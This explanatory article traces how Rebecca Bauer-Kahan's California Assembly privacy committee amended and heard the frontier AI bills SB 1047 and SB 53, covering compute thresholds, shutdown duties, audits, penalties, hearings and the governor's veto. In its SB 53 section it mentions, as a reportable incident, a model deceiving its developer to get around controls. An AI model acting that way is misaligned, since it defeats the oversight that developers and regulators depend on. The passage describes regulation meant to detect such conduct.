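# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee and California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

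## The committee, its chair and the route of a Senate bill

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, and chairs its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee heard both of Senator Scott Wiener's bills to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. It amended the first, SB 1047, in June 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that year. The committee amended the second, SB 53, in July 2025 and heard it again that September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

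### Frontier models and the two bills

Both bills concern frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the July hearing, explains the idea. Developers train such a model on very broad data and can then fine-tune it by training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Progress has come mostly from "scaling", or putting more resources into training, so the frontier models of any given year are roughly those trained with the most computing power.

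Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step by a computer. The figure is a total for the whole of training, though committee staff once mistakenly wrote of operations "per second" in 2025. SB 1047 also had rules for computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for that year's June hearing, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold of 10^25.

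The staff treated training compute as a rough proxy for danger. They granted in 2024 that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of grave harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Newsom criticised the measure more strongly in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The July 2025 text of SB 53 made that a consideration for any later revision of the threshold, along with whether outsiders could check the result.

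SB 1047 would have applied to developers of "covered models", mainly models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to set up safeguards, a shutdown capability and a written safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to assess the model's risks before release, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

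SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The developer still decides whether to release a model.

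### Bauer-Kahan and her own AI bills

Voters first elected Bauer-Kahan in 2018. Her district, the 16th, includes Orinda, Walnut Creek, Danville, Livermore and other towns east of San Francisco Bay. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Biography*, as a lawyer she led internal investigations at large corporations to bring them into compliance with environmental law, and worked with technology companies on copyright, trademark and trade-secret cases. She also taught appellate law and legal writing at two Bay Area universities. Internal investigations, in which a company checks its own conduct against a legal duty, resemble what Wiener's bills ask of AI developers, though the resemblance does not prove influence.

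Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chair of the privacy committee on 21 November 2023, effective immediately (California State Assembly, 2023). She replaced Jesse Gabriel and gave up the chair of the Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife. She had been chair for just under seven months when SB 1047 came before the committee. Rivas kept her in the post for the next session (Office of Speaker Robert Rivas, *Speaker Robert Rivas Announces New Assembly Committee Chair Appointments*, 2024), and she was still chair in November 2026.

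Her own AI legislation deals mainly with a different danger, software that makes unfair decisions about people. AB 331, her first attempt, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. AB 2930 followed in 2024 and applied to automated systems that play a substantial part in decisions with serious consequences for individuals. According to *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan* by the California Family Council, an advocacy group critical of her record, the bill would have made both developers and users of such tools assess and mitigate discrimination in housing, finance, insurance and health care. It died in the Senate. In 2025 she tried again with AB 1018, which would require disclosures about automated decisions in fields such as employment, housing, health care and criminal justice. At the end of that year it was on the Senate's inactive file, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer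 Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary*.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 and AB 1018 rely on risk assessments, as Wiener's bills do. They address smaller, more ordinary harms, such as being refused a job or flat, and nobody doubts that these already happen. Her AB 2885, which became law in 2024, put a single definition of "artificial intelligence" into several of California's codes, and SB 1047 (as amended in committee) and SB 53 use almost the same wording.

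### The committee

The committee covers privacy, data security and information technology, as well as false advertising, charitable solicitations, and weights and measures. It also oversees the state's Department of Technology, where the version of SB 1047 that reached the committee would have placed a new regulator.

AI was a fairly new part of the committee's work. It received 25 AI bills in the 2023–24 session, 22 of them in 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. In 2024 the committee received 96 bills on all subjects and heard 80 of them in ten hearings. In 2025 it received 90 bills, 20 of them on AI, and heard 83 in nine hearings.

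In 2024 the committee had 11 members, eight Democrats and three Republicans (Joe Patterson, the vice chair, with Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover). In 2025 it had 15, eleven Democrats and four Republicans (Dixon, now vice chair, with Carl DeMaio, Alexandra Macedo and Patterson). A bill needs votes from a majority of the whole membership, which meant six in 2024 and eight in 2025. The Democrats could therefore pass a bill without Republican votes even if two Democrats were missing in 2024, or three in 2025.

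### How a Senate bill passes through

A Senate bill goes to the Assembly after the full Senate passes it; the votes were 32–1 for SB 1047 and 37–0 for SB 53. The Assembly then refers the bill to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance. The *2025–2026 Committee Rules* of Bauer-Kahan's committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out the procedure there. These rules date from the session that considered SB 53, but they are based largely on standing rules of the Assembly and the legislature, so SB 1047 probably went through much the same procedure a year earlier.

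After a bill is referred to the committee, its author's office submits a background worksheet and supporting material at least ten days before the proposed hearing. The committee sets the date. A bill can have at most three hearing dates, and each postponement by the author uses one.

Every bill must have a **staff analysis**, which the public must be able to read at least 24 hours before the hearing. Organisations that want staff to record their position must write by noon on the Tuesday of the week before the hearing. The bill can change between the two deadlines. The bill tracker BillSponsor's page *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the committee's SB 1047 analysis to 17 June 2024, the day before the hearing. Opponents had about a day to study the rewritten bill, which staff printed in full in the analysis. The objections staff quoted from the California Chamber of Commerce were to the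 version before the rewrite.

An author can amend a bill alone until noon on the Friday eleven days before a Tuesday hearing. Staff work out committee amendments with the author's office and describe them in the analysis, and the author accepts them as part of the vote. To encourage early agreement, the rules let the chair hold a bill back until staff have studied any substantive amendment that is offered at the hearing but is not in the analysis. Some matters are still unsettled at the vote. With SB 1047, staff listed six on which Wiener had agreed to keep working with the committee afterward.

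At the hearing, the bill's author presents it, and two witnesses on each side speak for two minutes each. Main testimony therefore takes eight minutes, not counting the author's speech and members' questions. Everyone else in the room may give only a name, an organisation and a position. Bauer-Kahan announced the two-minute limit in April 2024, as recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), and again when SB 53 returned in September 2025. By April 2026 she was calling it "the usual" (CalMatters, 2026). The limit helps the committee get through long agendas. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2025) for 16 July listed 17 bills, with SB 53 first. In January 2026, on a day with only two bills, Bauer-Kahan gave each witness three minutes.

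Members vote by roll call. The bill needs a majority of all members, present or not, so abstaining or staying away does as much to stop it as voting no, but doesn't put a "no" on the record. A low count of noes is therefore weak evidence of agreement.

On 16 July 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows, members voted to pass SB 53 as amended and send it to the Appropriations Committee, which weighs the cost to the state. Committee amendments enter the text almost at once. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers a version dated 17 July, one day after the hearing. A bill that passes Appropriations goes to the full Assembly, then back to the Senate, which must accept the Assembly's changes before the bill goes to the governor. If the Assembly amends a bill substantially on the floor, the bill may have to return to a policy committee first, which is why SB 53 had its second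 hearing there.

### What the chair controls

The chair has one vote among 11 or 15, and her power lies mostly in what happens before the roll call. She may decline to set a hearing if an author's paperwork is late or lacks the detail staff need. She decides whether to hear similar bills together, how much testimony to allow and whether a late amendment can go ahead. She also oversees the staff who negotiate and draft committee amendments. Members hear her opinion before they vote. In January 2026 she told them that both bills on the agenda had "a high recommendation from the chair", according to CalMatters (2026).

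An author can reject the committee's amendments, but must then find six or eight votes, possibly against the chair's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023), reporting the appointments of November 2023, described chairs as having significant power over which bills survive. The committee's own figures are consistent with that description but don't quite prove it. Sixteen of the bills it received in 2024 never had a hearing there, but some authors may have dropped theirs. The measures that died in the committee in the 2023–24 session included AJR 6, a resolution urging the federal government to halt for six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

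Bauer-Kahan's power as chair also has limits. She cannot preside over a bill of which she is the sole or lead author, a majority of members can suspend the committee's rules, and the Speaker can remove a chair as well as appoint one. In the same letter that appointed Bauer-Kahan, the Speaker replaced the chairs of more than a dozen other committees.

### The Judiciary Committee's share

Both bills also went through the Assembly Judiciary Committee. FastDemocracy's *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan* lists her as a member of that committee too. Judiciary handles product liability, tort liability (civil claims for harm) and the Civil Code, according to *Standing Committees* from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, so it was the committee for questions of who could sue an AI company and how the law should protect employees who report one. The privacy committee's staff accepted this in 2024,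 when they recorded Wiener's promise to work with Judiciary on reworking enforcement and widening whistleblower protection. Wiener also made the whistleblower promise to members at the hearing, according to CalMatters. But the privacy committee dealt with enforcement too, in its July 2025 amendments to SB 53.

The two bills went through Bauer-Kahan's committee and the Assembly Judiciary Committee in opposite orders. SB 1047 went to her committee on 18 June 2024 and to Judiciary on 2 July, so Judiciary could revise what her committee had written. SB 53 passed Judiciary 12–0 on 1 July 2025 and reached her committee on 16 July. Wiener amended the bill between the two hearings, on 8 July, so Bauer-Kahan's committee was the first in the Assembly to hear the July version and the last policy committee to amend it before Appropriations. The bill had started the year much smaller. The Senate Judiciary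 Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from April, describes only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

### Staff analyses and the chair's own words

Committee staff write the bill analyses, although Bauer-Kahan's name appears at the top. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), dated July 2025, lists John Bennett of the committee's staff as the person who prepared it. Since staff work under the chair, an analysis is good evidence of what the committee proposed and of its stated reasons, but it is not her personal statement. In June 2024, for instance, staff defended SB 1047's risk assessments as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry, wording that Bauer-Kahan may well have agreed with but that should be attributed to staff.

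Her remarks at hearings are her own. The transcripts come from CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, and are partly produced by speech-recognition software, which makes mistakes. In the transcript for 2 April 2024 she appears to welcome a new member with "zero, here she is", where she presumably said "Oh". A missing "not" could reverse her position, so the video is more reliable where the exact wording matters.

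## SB 1047 in committee, June 2024

Two Senate policy committees passed SB 1047 by votes of 9–0 and 11–0 in April 2024, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor. Wiener amended the bill on 5 June, two days after the Assembly referred it to Bauer-Kahan's committee. Committee staff then rewrote the amended text.

Committee staff explained the rewrite of SB 1047 in their analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). They wrote in support of the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but they agreed with its opponents about several drafting faults.

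### What the committee changed

The largest change was to remove the "limited duty exemption", which let a developer exempt a covered model from most of the bill's duties. To qualify, the developer had to determine before training that the model would score lower than a harmless reference model on every relevant benchmark and would be no more capable overall, then certify this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called the rule a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model that did not exist, and could not train the model before testing it. Staff also found the rule confusing and saw little reason for a bill that treats models above a certain size as inherently risky to exempt some of them entirely.

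Developers could avoid the catch-22 under the 5 June text, which also allowed them to train a model under the full set of safeguards, test it afterward and claim the exemption then. The committee removed both routes to the exemption, so CalChamber's complaint that it was unworkable helped produce a bill without one.

Staff relaxed the bill's rule on training and tightened its rule on release. The old text required developers to refrain from training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, while the new text required reasonable measures to keep the model from posing such a risk. The old rule on release also used the word "refrain", which staff, citing Merriam-Webster, argued might only oblige a developer to try its best. A court might well have read the word as a ban anyway, but the amended bill stated explicitly that a developer "shall not" release a covered model that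 poses such a risk, or use it commercially or publicly.

The old bill also exempted "derivative models" from most duties, and its definition of them included unmodified copies, even those belonging to the original developer. A developer could therefore train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and "covered model derivatives". Staff closed a similar gap in the definition of "developer", which excluded computing clusters. They asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill by buying the cluster it used to train its next model.

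Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, worried most about the requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown", since they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The 5 June text included an exception about licences that was meant to spare them, but CalChamber found it hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with a shorter rule that a developer must be able to stop the training of a covered model, the model itself, and any derivatives the developer controls. Staff added that developers could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware instead of the model.

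The committee had less success with an exception for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without AI. Staff gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot's creator, because a person could just as easily have used a knife. Staff narrowed the exception to harms from information that is already public, but admitted that this was imperfect, partly because another advanced AI might have put the information online. Wiener promised to keep working on the exception.

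The amendments made audits compulsory: from 1 January 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Under the earlier version, the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, only had to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The Division would also issue yearly regulations, starting by 2027, to update the computing-power threshold for covered models. Because one office would then decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly it applied, staff put a five-member Board of Frontier Models over it. The governor would appoint three members, from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. The Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one. Staff also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government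 Operations Agency.

Apart from increases for inflation, only the Legislature, not the Division, could change the $100 million cost floor. Staff noted that if computing became cheap enough, the bill would no longer cover models trained with 10^26 operations, however dangerous they were. The floor would also have limited the Division's power to cover smaller models. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, put the cost of a 10^26 model at $100 million or more. If it cost exactly $100 million, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would cost about $10 million, and the bill would not cover it even if the Division lowered the threshold to 10^25. Yet staff had cited a dangerous 10^25 model as a reason for making the threshold adjustable.

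### The fine-tuning example

Staff saw a more serious problem in the rule on fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would count as the developer of a new covered model and take over responsibility for it. Below that line the original developer stayed responsible. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the line falls at 30% of the original computing power. (The 5 June text seems to have set it at 25% of whatever the original training took.)

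In the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining, and they compared two figures to show why. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked specification, which someone posted on Twitter in 2023, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The ratio is therefore:

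13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

That is 65 million tokens of original training for every token of fine-tuning. The bill counts operations, not tokens, but a given model uses roughly the same number of operations per token, so the ratio of computing power should be similar. Thirty percent of 13 trillion tokens is 3.9 trillion, so someone could fine-tune such a model with almost 20 million times the amount that starts to change it, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

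Staff warned that the leak "may not be entirely reliable", though they thought it was roughly right. Even if the true figure were one-tenth as big, the ratio would still be 6.5 million, so the argument would hold. The argument is weaker in moving from changed behaviour to dangerous behaviour. A couple of hundred thousand tokens can alter a model's tone without making it better at designing weapons, and staff did not say how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe. They expected evidence on that to emerge, and let the Division revise this threshold too from 2027.

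The $100 million floor did not apply to fine-tuning, so the Division would have had more freedom to lower the fine-tuning threshold. Lowering it would shift responsibility to whoever modified the model, but would also bring much smaller companies under the bill.

### The hearing on 18 June

Wiener accepted the amendments at the start of his presentation. One of his witnesses was Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill. Kagan argued that voluntary commitments put companies that honour them at a disadvantage, because less careful rivals can pull ahead.

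Ronak Daylami spoke for CalChamber, which was still reviewing the amendments. Daylami credited the committee with the most substantial changes so far and a more straightforward structure, but said the amendments did little to address CalChamber's main concerns. In Daylami's view, the thresholds were still arbitrary, and developers would still be liable for other people's misuse of their models and might have to shut down harmless products built on them. Daylami also objected that the Division could now change who was covered, and argued that such liability turned a simple assessment into "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself".

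The other opposition witness, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, conceded that the bill would not cover the company's current model. The scientist feared that the bill might one day cover the company's models, or that a larger model that small companies had built their products on might be shut down.

Wiener replied that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped the safety evaluation. But according to the staff's summary, the amended bill also let the Attorney General act on an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

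Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked what the testing would involve. Chris Painter, policy director of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that researches ways to test AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that testing the models of the day would take "single-digit weeks". He said it would cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. METR took no position on the bill, which makes its estimate more useful than either side's. But the estimate covers only the tests, and CalChamber's main objection was to liability. The models Painter had in mind were also smaller than those the bill would cover. Irwin also doubted that the Division could hire enough technical experts, and Wiener agreed that the state would have to pay enough to attract them.

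Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair, complained about the late amendments. He said people had stood outside his office the day before, trying to work out what the amendments did. He called them a "big rewrite" and wanted time to hear from the companies affected, but he did not think Wiener's aim was "crazy" and did not commit to opposing the bill. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timetable. She said her staff had been sending emails "long into the night" and that the Judiciary Committee would discuss the bill again.

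### Bauer-Kahan's case for the bill

Bauer-Kahan spoke after the other members. According to the CalMatters transcript, she first defended the amendments for making the bill clearer. She said that as a "former regulatory lawyer" she wanted a bill that people could understand and follow, and she hoped even its opponents would feel they now had one.

Her main argument was about when the law should act. It usually waits until somebody has done harm, and she asked whether it should still wait when the harm could be catastrophic and the state could prevent it. The scientist from the weather company had already answered that the state should enforce its laws on fraud and cybersecurity and leave the underlying mathematics alone. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records a fuller reply two weeks later from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California,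 Berkeley. He called both the risks and the tests hypothetical, and wanted the state to fund research and public benchmarks before it required anything. He said nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s. The car comparison supports Stoica's position only if early AI accidents are small enough to learn from, but the bill's critical harms are catastrophic by definition.

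Bauer-Kahan also observed that nobody had objected to her directly about the bill's definition of critical harm. Her point was fair but limited, because the dispute was about whether the developer of an AI model should have to prevent harms such as a chemical attack, not whether they would be terrible. The definition was also unfinished, since Wiener had just promised further work on the exception for public information.

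She added that many of CalChamber's members already carried out risk assessments, so the bill would require nothing new of most of them. Wiener had made the same point about the safety commitments that large AI companies announced in Seoul a few weeks earlier. Daylami's objection about liability is the natural reply, because a company may willingly run its own tests but not want the Attorney General to judge them. Bauer-Kahan called liability an important question and left it to the Judiciary Committee.

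Bauer-Kahan pressed Daylami hardest on the European Union's AI Act. She believed that companies would have to do significantly more to comply with it than with SB 1047, and asked why California's request was unreasonable. Daylami said that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the Act, but had heard that the bill went further in some respects, and perhaps further than the federal government. Bauer-Kahan asked which federal rules anyone could enforce. Daylami named none and said that California should first see what came of the federal work, to avoid conflicting standards. Bauer-Kahan overstated one point, saying that everyone expected the Act to require licensing for models this risky. The Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence.

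Bauer-Kahan said that open models carried "serious risks" but were also important to competition. Her compromise was that developers should test a model before releasing it but need not be able to shut it down once it was out of their control. She also expected CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, to increase competition, and thought it might turn out to be one of the bill's best features. Stoica disagreed. He told the Judiciary Committee that three of the six best open models already came from China, and predicted that everyone would be using foreign ones within a year of the bill's passage.

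Wiener had called the bill "light touch" several times that afternoon, and Patterson said nobody else had described it to him that way. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had just removed an exemption and made audits mandatory, told Wiener, "I don't know that I'd use the word light touch, Senator," and called the bill "reasonable" instead.

The bill had five votes after the first roll call, one short of the six it needed, and Bauer-Kahan held the vote open for absent members. The final count was 8–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that every Democrat voted for the bill and the three Republicans did not vote. The Republicans probably abstained on purpose, since Patterson and Hoover had spoken in the debate and all three voted no the same day on SB 1272, a bill about gift certificates.

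### The amendments after June, and the veto

The Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on 2 July and passed it 9–1. Bauer-Kahan took no part in the debate. The bill's published history gives only the vote totals, but she probably voted aye, since she was one of nine Democrats among the twelve members listed on the committee's agenda. Patterson, who also sat on Judiciary, now said that testing was a good idea and that the penalties might be too heavy. He asked whether Newsom would support the bill, since the governor seemed to favour a hands-off approach. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener replied.

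The biggest changes came in August. Wiener amended the bill on industry advice and removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Most of the new powers that the privacy committee created in June had gone to the Division, but most of these survived in another form, as a comparison with BillSponsor's digest of the final bill shows.

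| Subject | Committee version, June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Abolished | Still absent |
| Updates to the computing threshold | Frontier Model Division, yearly from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, yearly from 2027, with the board's approval |
| Audits | Certificate needed before use or release, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
| Board of Frontier Models | Supervises the Division | Approves the agency's regulations |
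| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Shutdown | Training, the model and derivatives the developer controls | Duty kept |
| Copies and other derivatives | Developer responsible for them | Ban on release still covers them |

Audits would therefore have started two years earlier, but the digest mentions no certificate that a developer must obtain before release. The ban became narrower, because "will" is harder to show than "can". The final bill also protected contractors' employees, and let employees report an unreasonable risk even if the developer had broken no rule. The definition of a covered model would still have changed over time, according to *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), which the law firm Morgan Lewis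 wrote for its clients while the bill awaited its last Senate vote.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August. Bauer-Kahan voted aye, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Irwin and Liz Ortega, who had both supported the bill in her committee, did not vote aye. The Senate, which had passed the bill 32–1 in May, accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

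Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which had been Bauer-Kahan's main argument in June. But he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security because it overlooked the danger from smaller models. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. CalChamber had similarly complained to the committee that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. The June amendments did not address Newsom's objection about smaller models, because they kept the $100 million floor.

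## SB 53 in committee, July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to Open States. For six months he limited the bill to whistleblower protections and CalCompute while he waited for a report that Newsom had ordered.

### The working group's report

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote many of its recommendations into SB 53 on 8 July, eight days before Bauer-Kahan's committee heard the bill.

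Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 did not rest on evidence about where AI was heading. In the staff analysis, Bennett called this an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act. A disclosure law partly avoids this problem, because the state can demand information about a model before anyone has proved it dangerous.

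The working group compared the AI industry to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The comparison fits only in part, because AI developers may not fully understand their own models. The working group acknowledged this and argued for outside assessment of models as well as disclosure.

The 8 July text required a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, and to publish a transparency report with each new model. The developer also had to tell the Attorney General about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. These included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output) and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. The public could report incidents too, as the working group had recommended. The bill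 set no safety standard that a model had to meet.

CalChamber also claimed the working group's support. The group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. CalChamber objected that one of the bill's "dangerous capabilities" was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which existing software can do. Staff replied that each capability on the list had required expert knowledge before frontier models. CalChamber had a point about the wording, since the bill specified "expert-level assistance" for weapons but not for cyberattacks. But the bill counted a capability only if it could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, which excludes most hacking.

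### The committee's amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out its amendments, with staff's reasons for them, in a 53-page analysis.

Before the committee amended it, the bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It had no test based on money, as the policy-tracking firm MultiState pointed out in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, nevertheless attacked the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047, not SB 53. The committee added a requirement that the developer have had gross revenue above $100 million in the previous calendar year. Staff wanted to spare startups, and noted that the AI company Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in a transparency proposal on 7 July. They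 also cited the working group's view that computing power works best as "an initial filter".

But revenue doesn't indicate a model's danger any better than computing power does. A new company with a billion dollars from investors and no revenue could train a model above the computing threshold without being covered by the bill. The Attorney General could update the definition starting in 2027, but could not extend it to poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier without a new law.

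The committee also specified that the 10^26 operations include fine-tuning as well as the original training. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The new wording left it unclear whether a company that lightly modified another firm's model would have to count the computing power that firm had used to train it.

**Capability thresholds.** The 8 July text would have required developers to describe how they tested for risks, but not the threshold at which a result would concern them. Staff pointed out that leading companies already published such thresholds. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an "early warning" level for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The amendments required every large developer to publish its thresholds, how it would test for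 them and what it would do if a model reached one. The developer also had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed a threshold.

Staff expected outside experts to run their own tests against the published thresholds and check the companies' results. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and having to report when a threshold is crossed would give it a reason to set them high.

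Unlike SB 1047, the amended SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. Staff limited the rule to those copies to avoid burdening developers of open models.

**Urgent reports.** Staff doubted that 15 days was fast enough to report an emergency, or that the Attorney General was the right person to notify. New York's comparable bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, allowed 72 hours. The committee kept the 15-day report and added a 24-hour one for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers would have to make the 24-hour report to a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Staff gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon.

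Under the earlier text, only the Attorney General would have seen the incident reports, and staff worried that other officials would miss dangers they could act on. The committee let the Attorney General share reports with the governor, the Legislature and government agencies. From 2027, the Attorney General would also produce a yearly summary of incidents and whistleblower reports, without naming companies. Staff described this as a public report, though the amended text only required the Attorney General to send it to the Legislature and the governor. Because the bill covered so few companies, the summary might have to be vague to keep them anonymous. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations later put the cost to the Attorney General's department at about $2 million a year, including eight staff.

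**Penalties.** The 8 July text left the amounts blank. The committee filled them in according to what the developer knew and how much danger it caused:

| Violation by a large developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 |
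| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

A company that published a document late could avoid a first penalty by publishing it within 30 days of the Attorney General's notice. CalChamber had asked for at least 60 days. For any company the bill covered, the lowest penalty would amount to at most 0.01% of yearly revenue, so it would hardly deter a company that wanted to keep a document private. But deliberately withholding the document would count as a knowing violation, with a maximum penalty ten times as high.

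The committee also halved the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, from the death or serious injury of more than 100 people in the 8 July text to more than 50. The analysis's opening summary still gives 100 because it describes the bill before the amendments. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's CalMatters guide to the bill, gives 50. Staff gave reasons for the other main changes but not for this one, although it widened the range of dangers that developers had to plan for and that employees could safely report.

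### The dispute over audits

From 2030, each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The Attorney General would receive a short summary within 30 days. SB 1047 had also required audits, but from an earlier date.

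Staff compared a developer without an auditor to a student grading their own exam. They relied mainly on the working group, which had called third-party assessment essential and listed its strengths: thousands of outside people are willing to test models, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. These are good reasons to let independent researchers examine models, but under the committee's audit requirement the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and the amended text did not define "independent" or require accreditation. Staff wrote that audits would help establish whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. However, the text did not require auditors to judge that, so a company with a weak but clearly written protocol could pass every year.

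Staff also overstated the working group's historical evidence. They wrote that independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis, but the passage they quoted claims only that outside assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions.

The committee's other precedent was New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses of the state's legislature. Staff wrote that the act required independent audits and called this arguably its most significant difference from SB 53. At the hearing, Ronak Daylami, again speaking for CalChamber, said the version New York passed had no such requirement.

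Daylami was right. The footnote in the staff analysis links to print A, an earlier version of the act, but New York's lawmakers passed print B, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that the audit requirement was "no longer a part" of the act, and that lawmakers had also removed the whistleblower protections, which staff had credited to it too. The law that New York eventually adopted requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. SB 53 had already included that requirement before the committee amended it.

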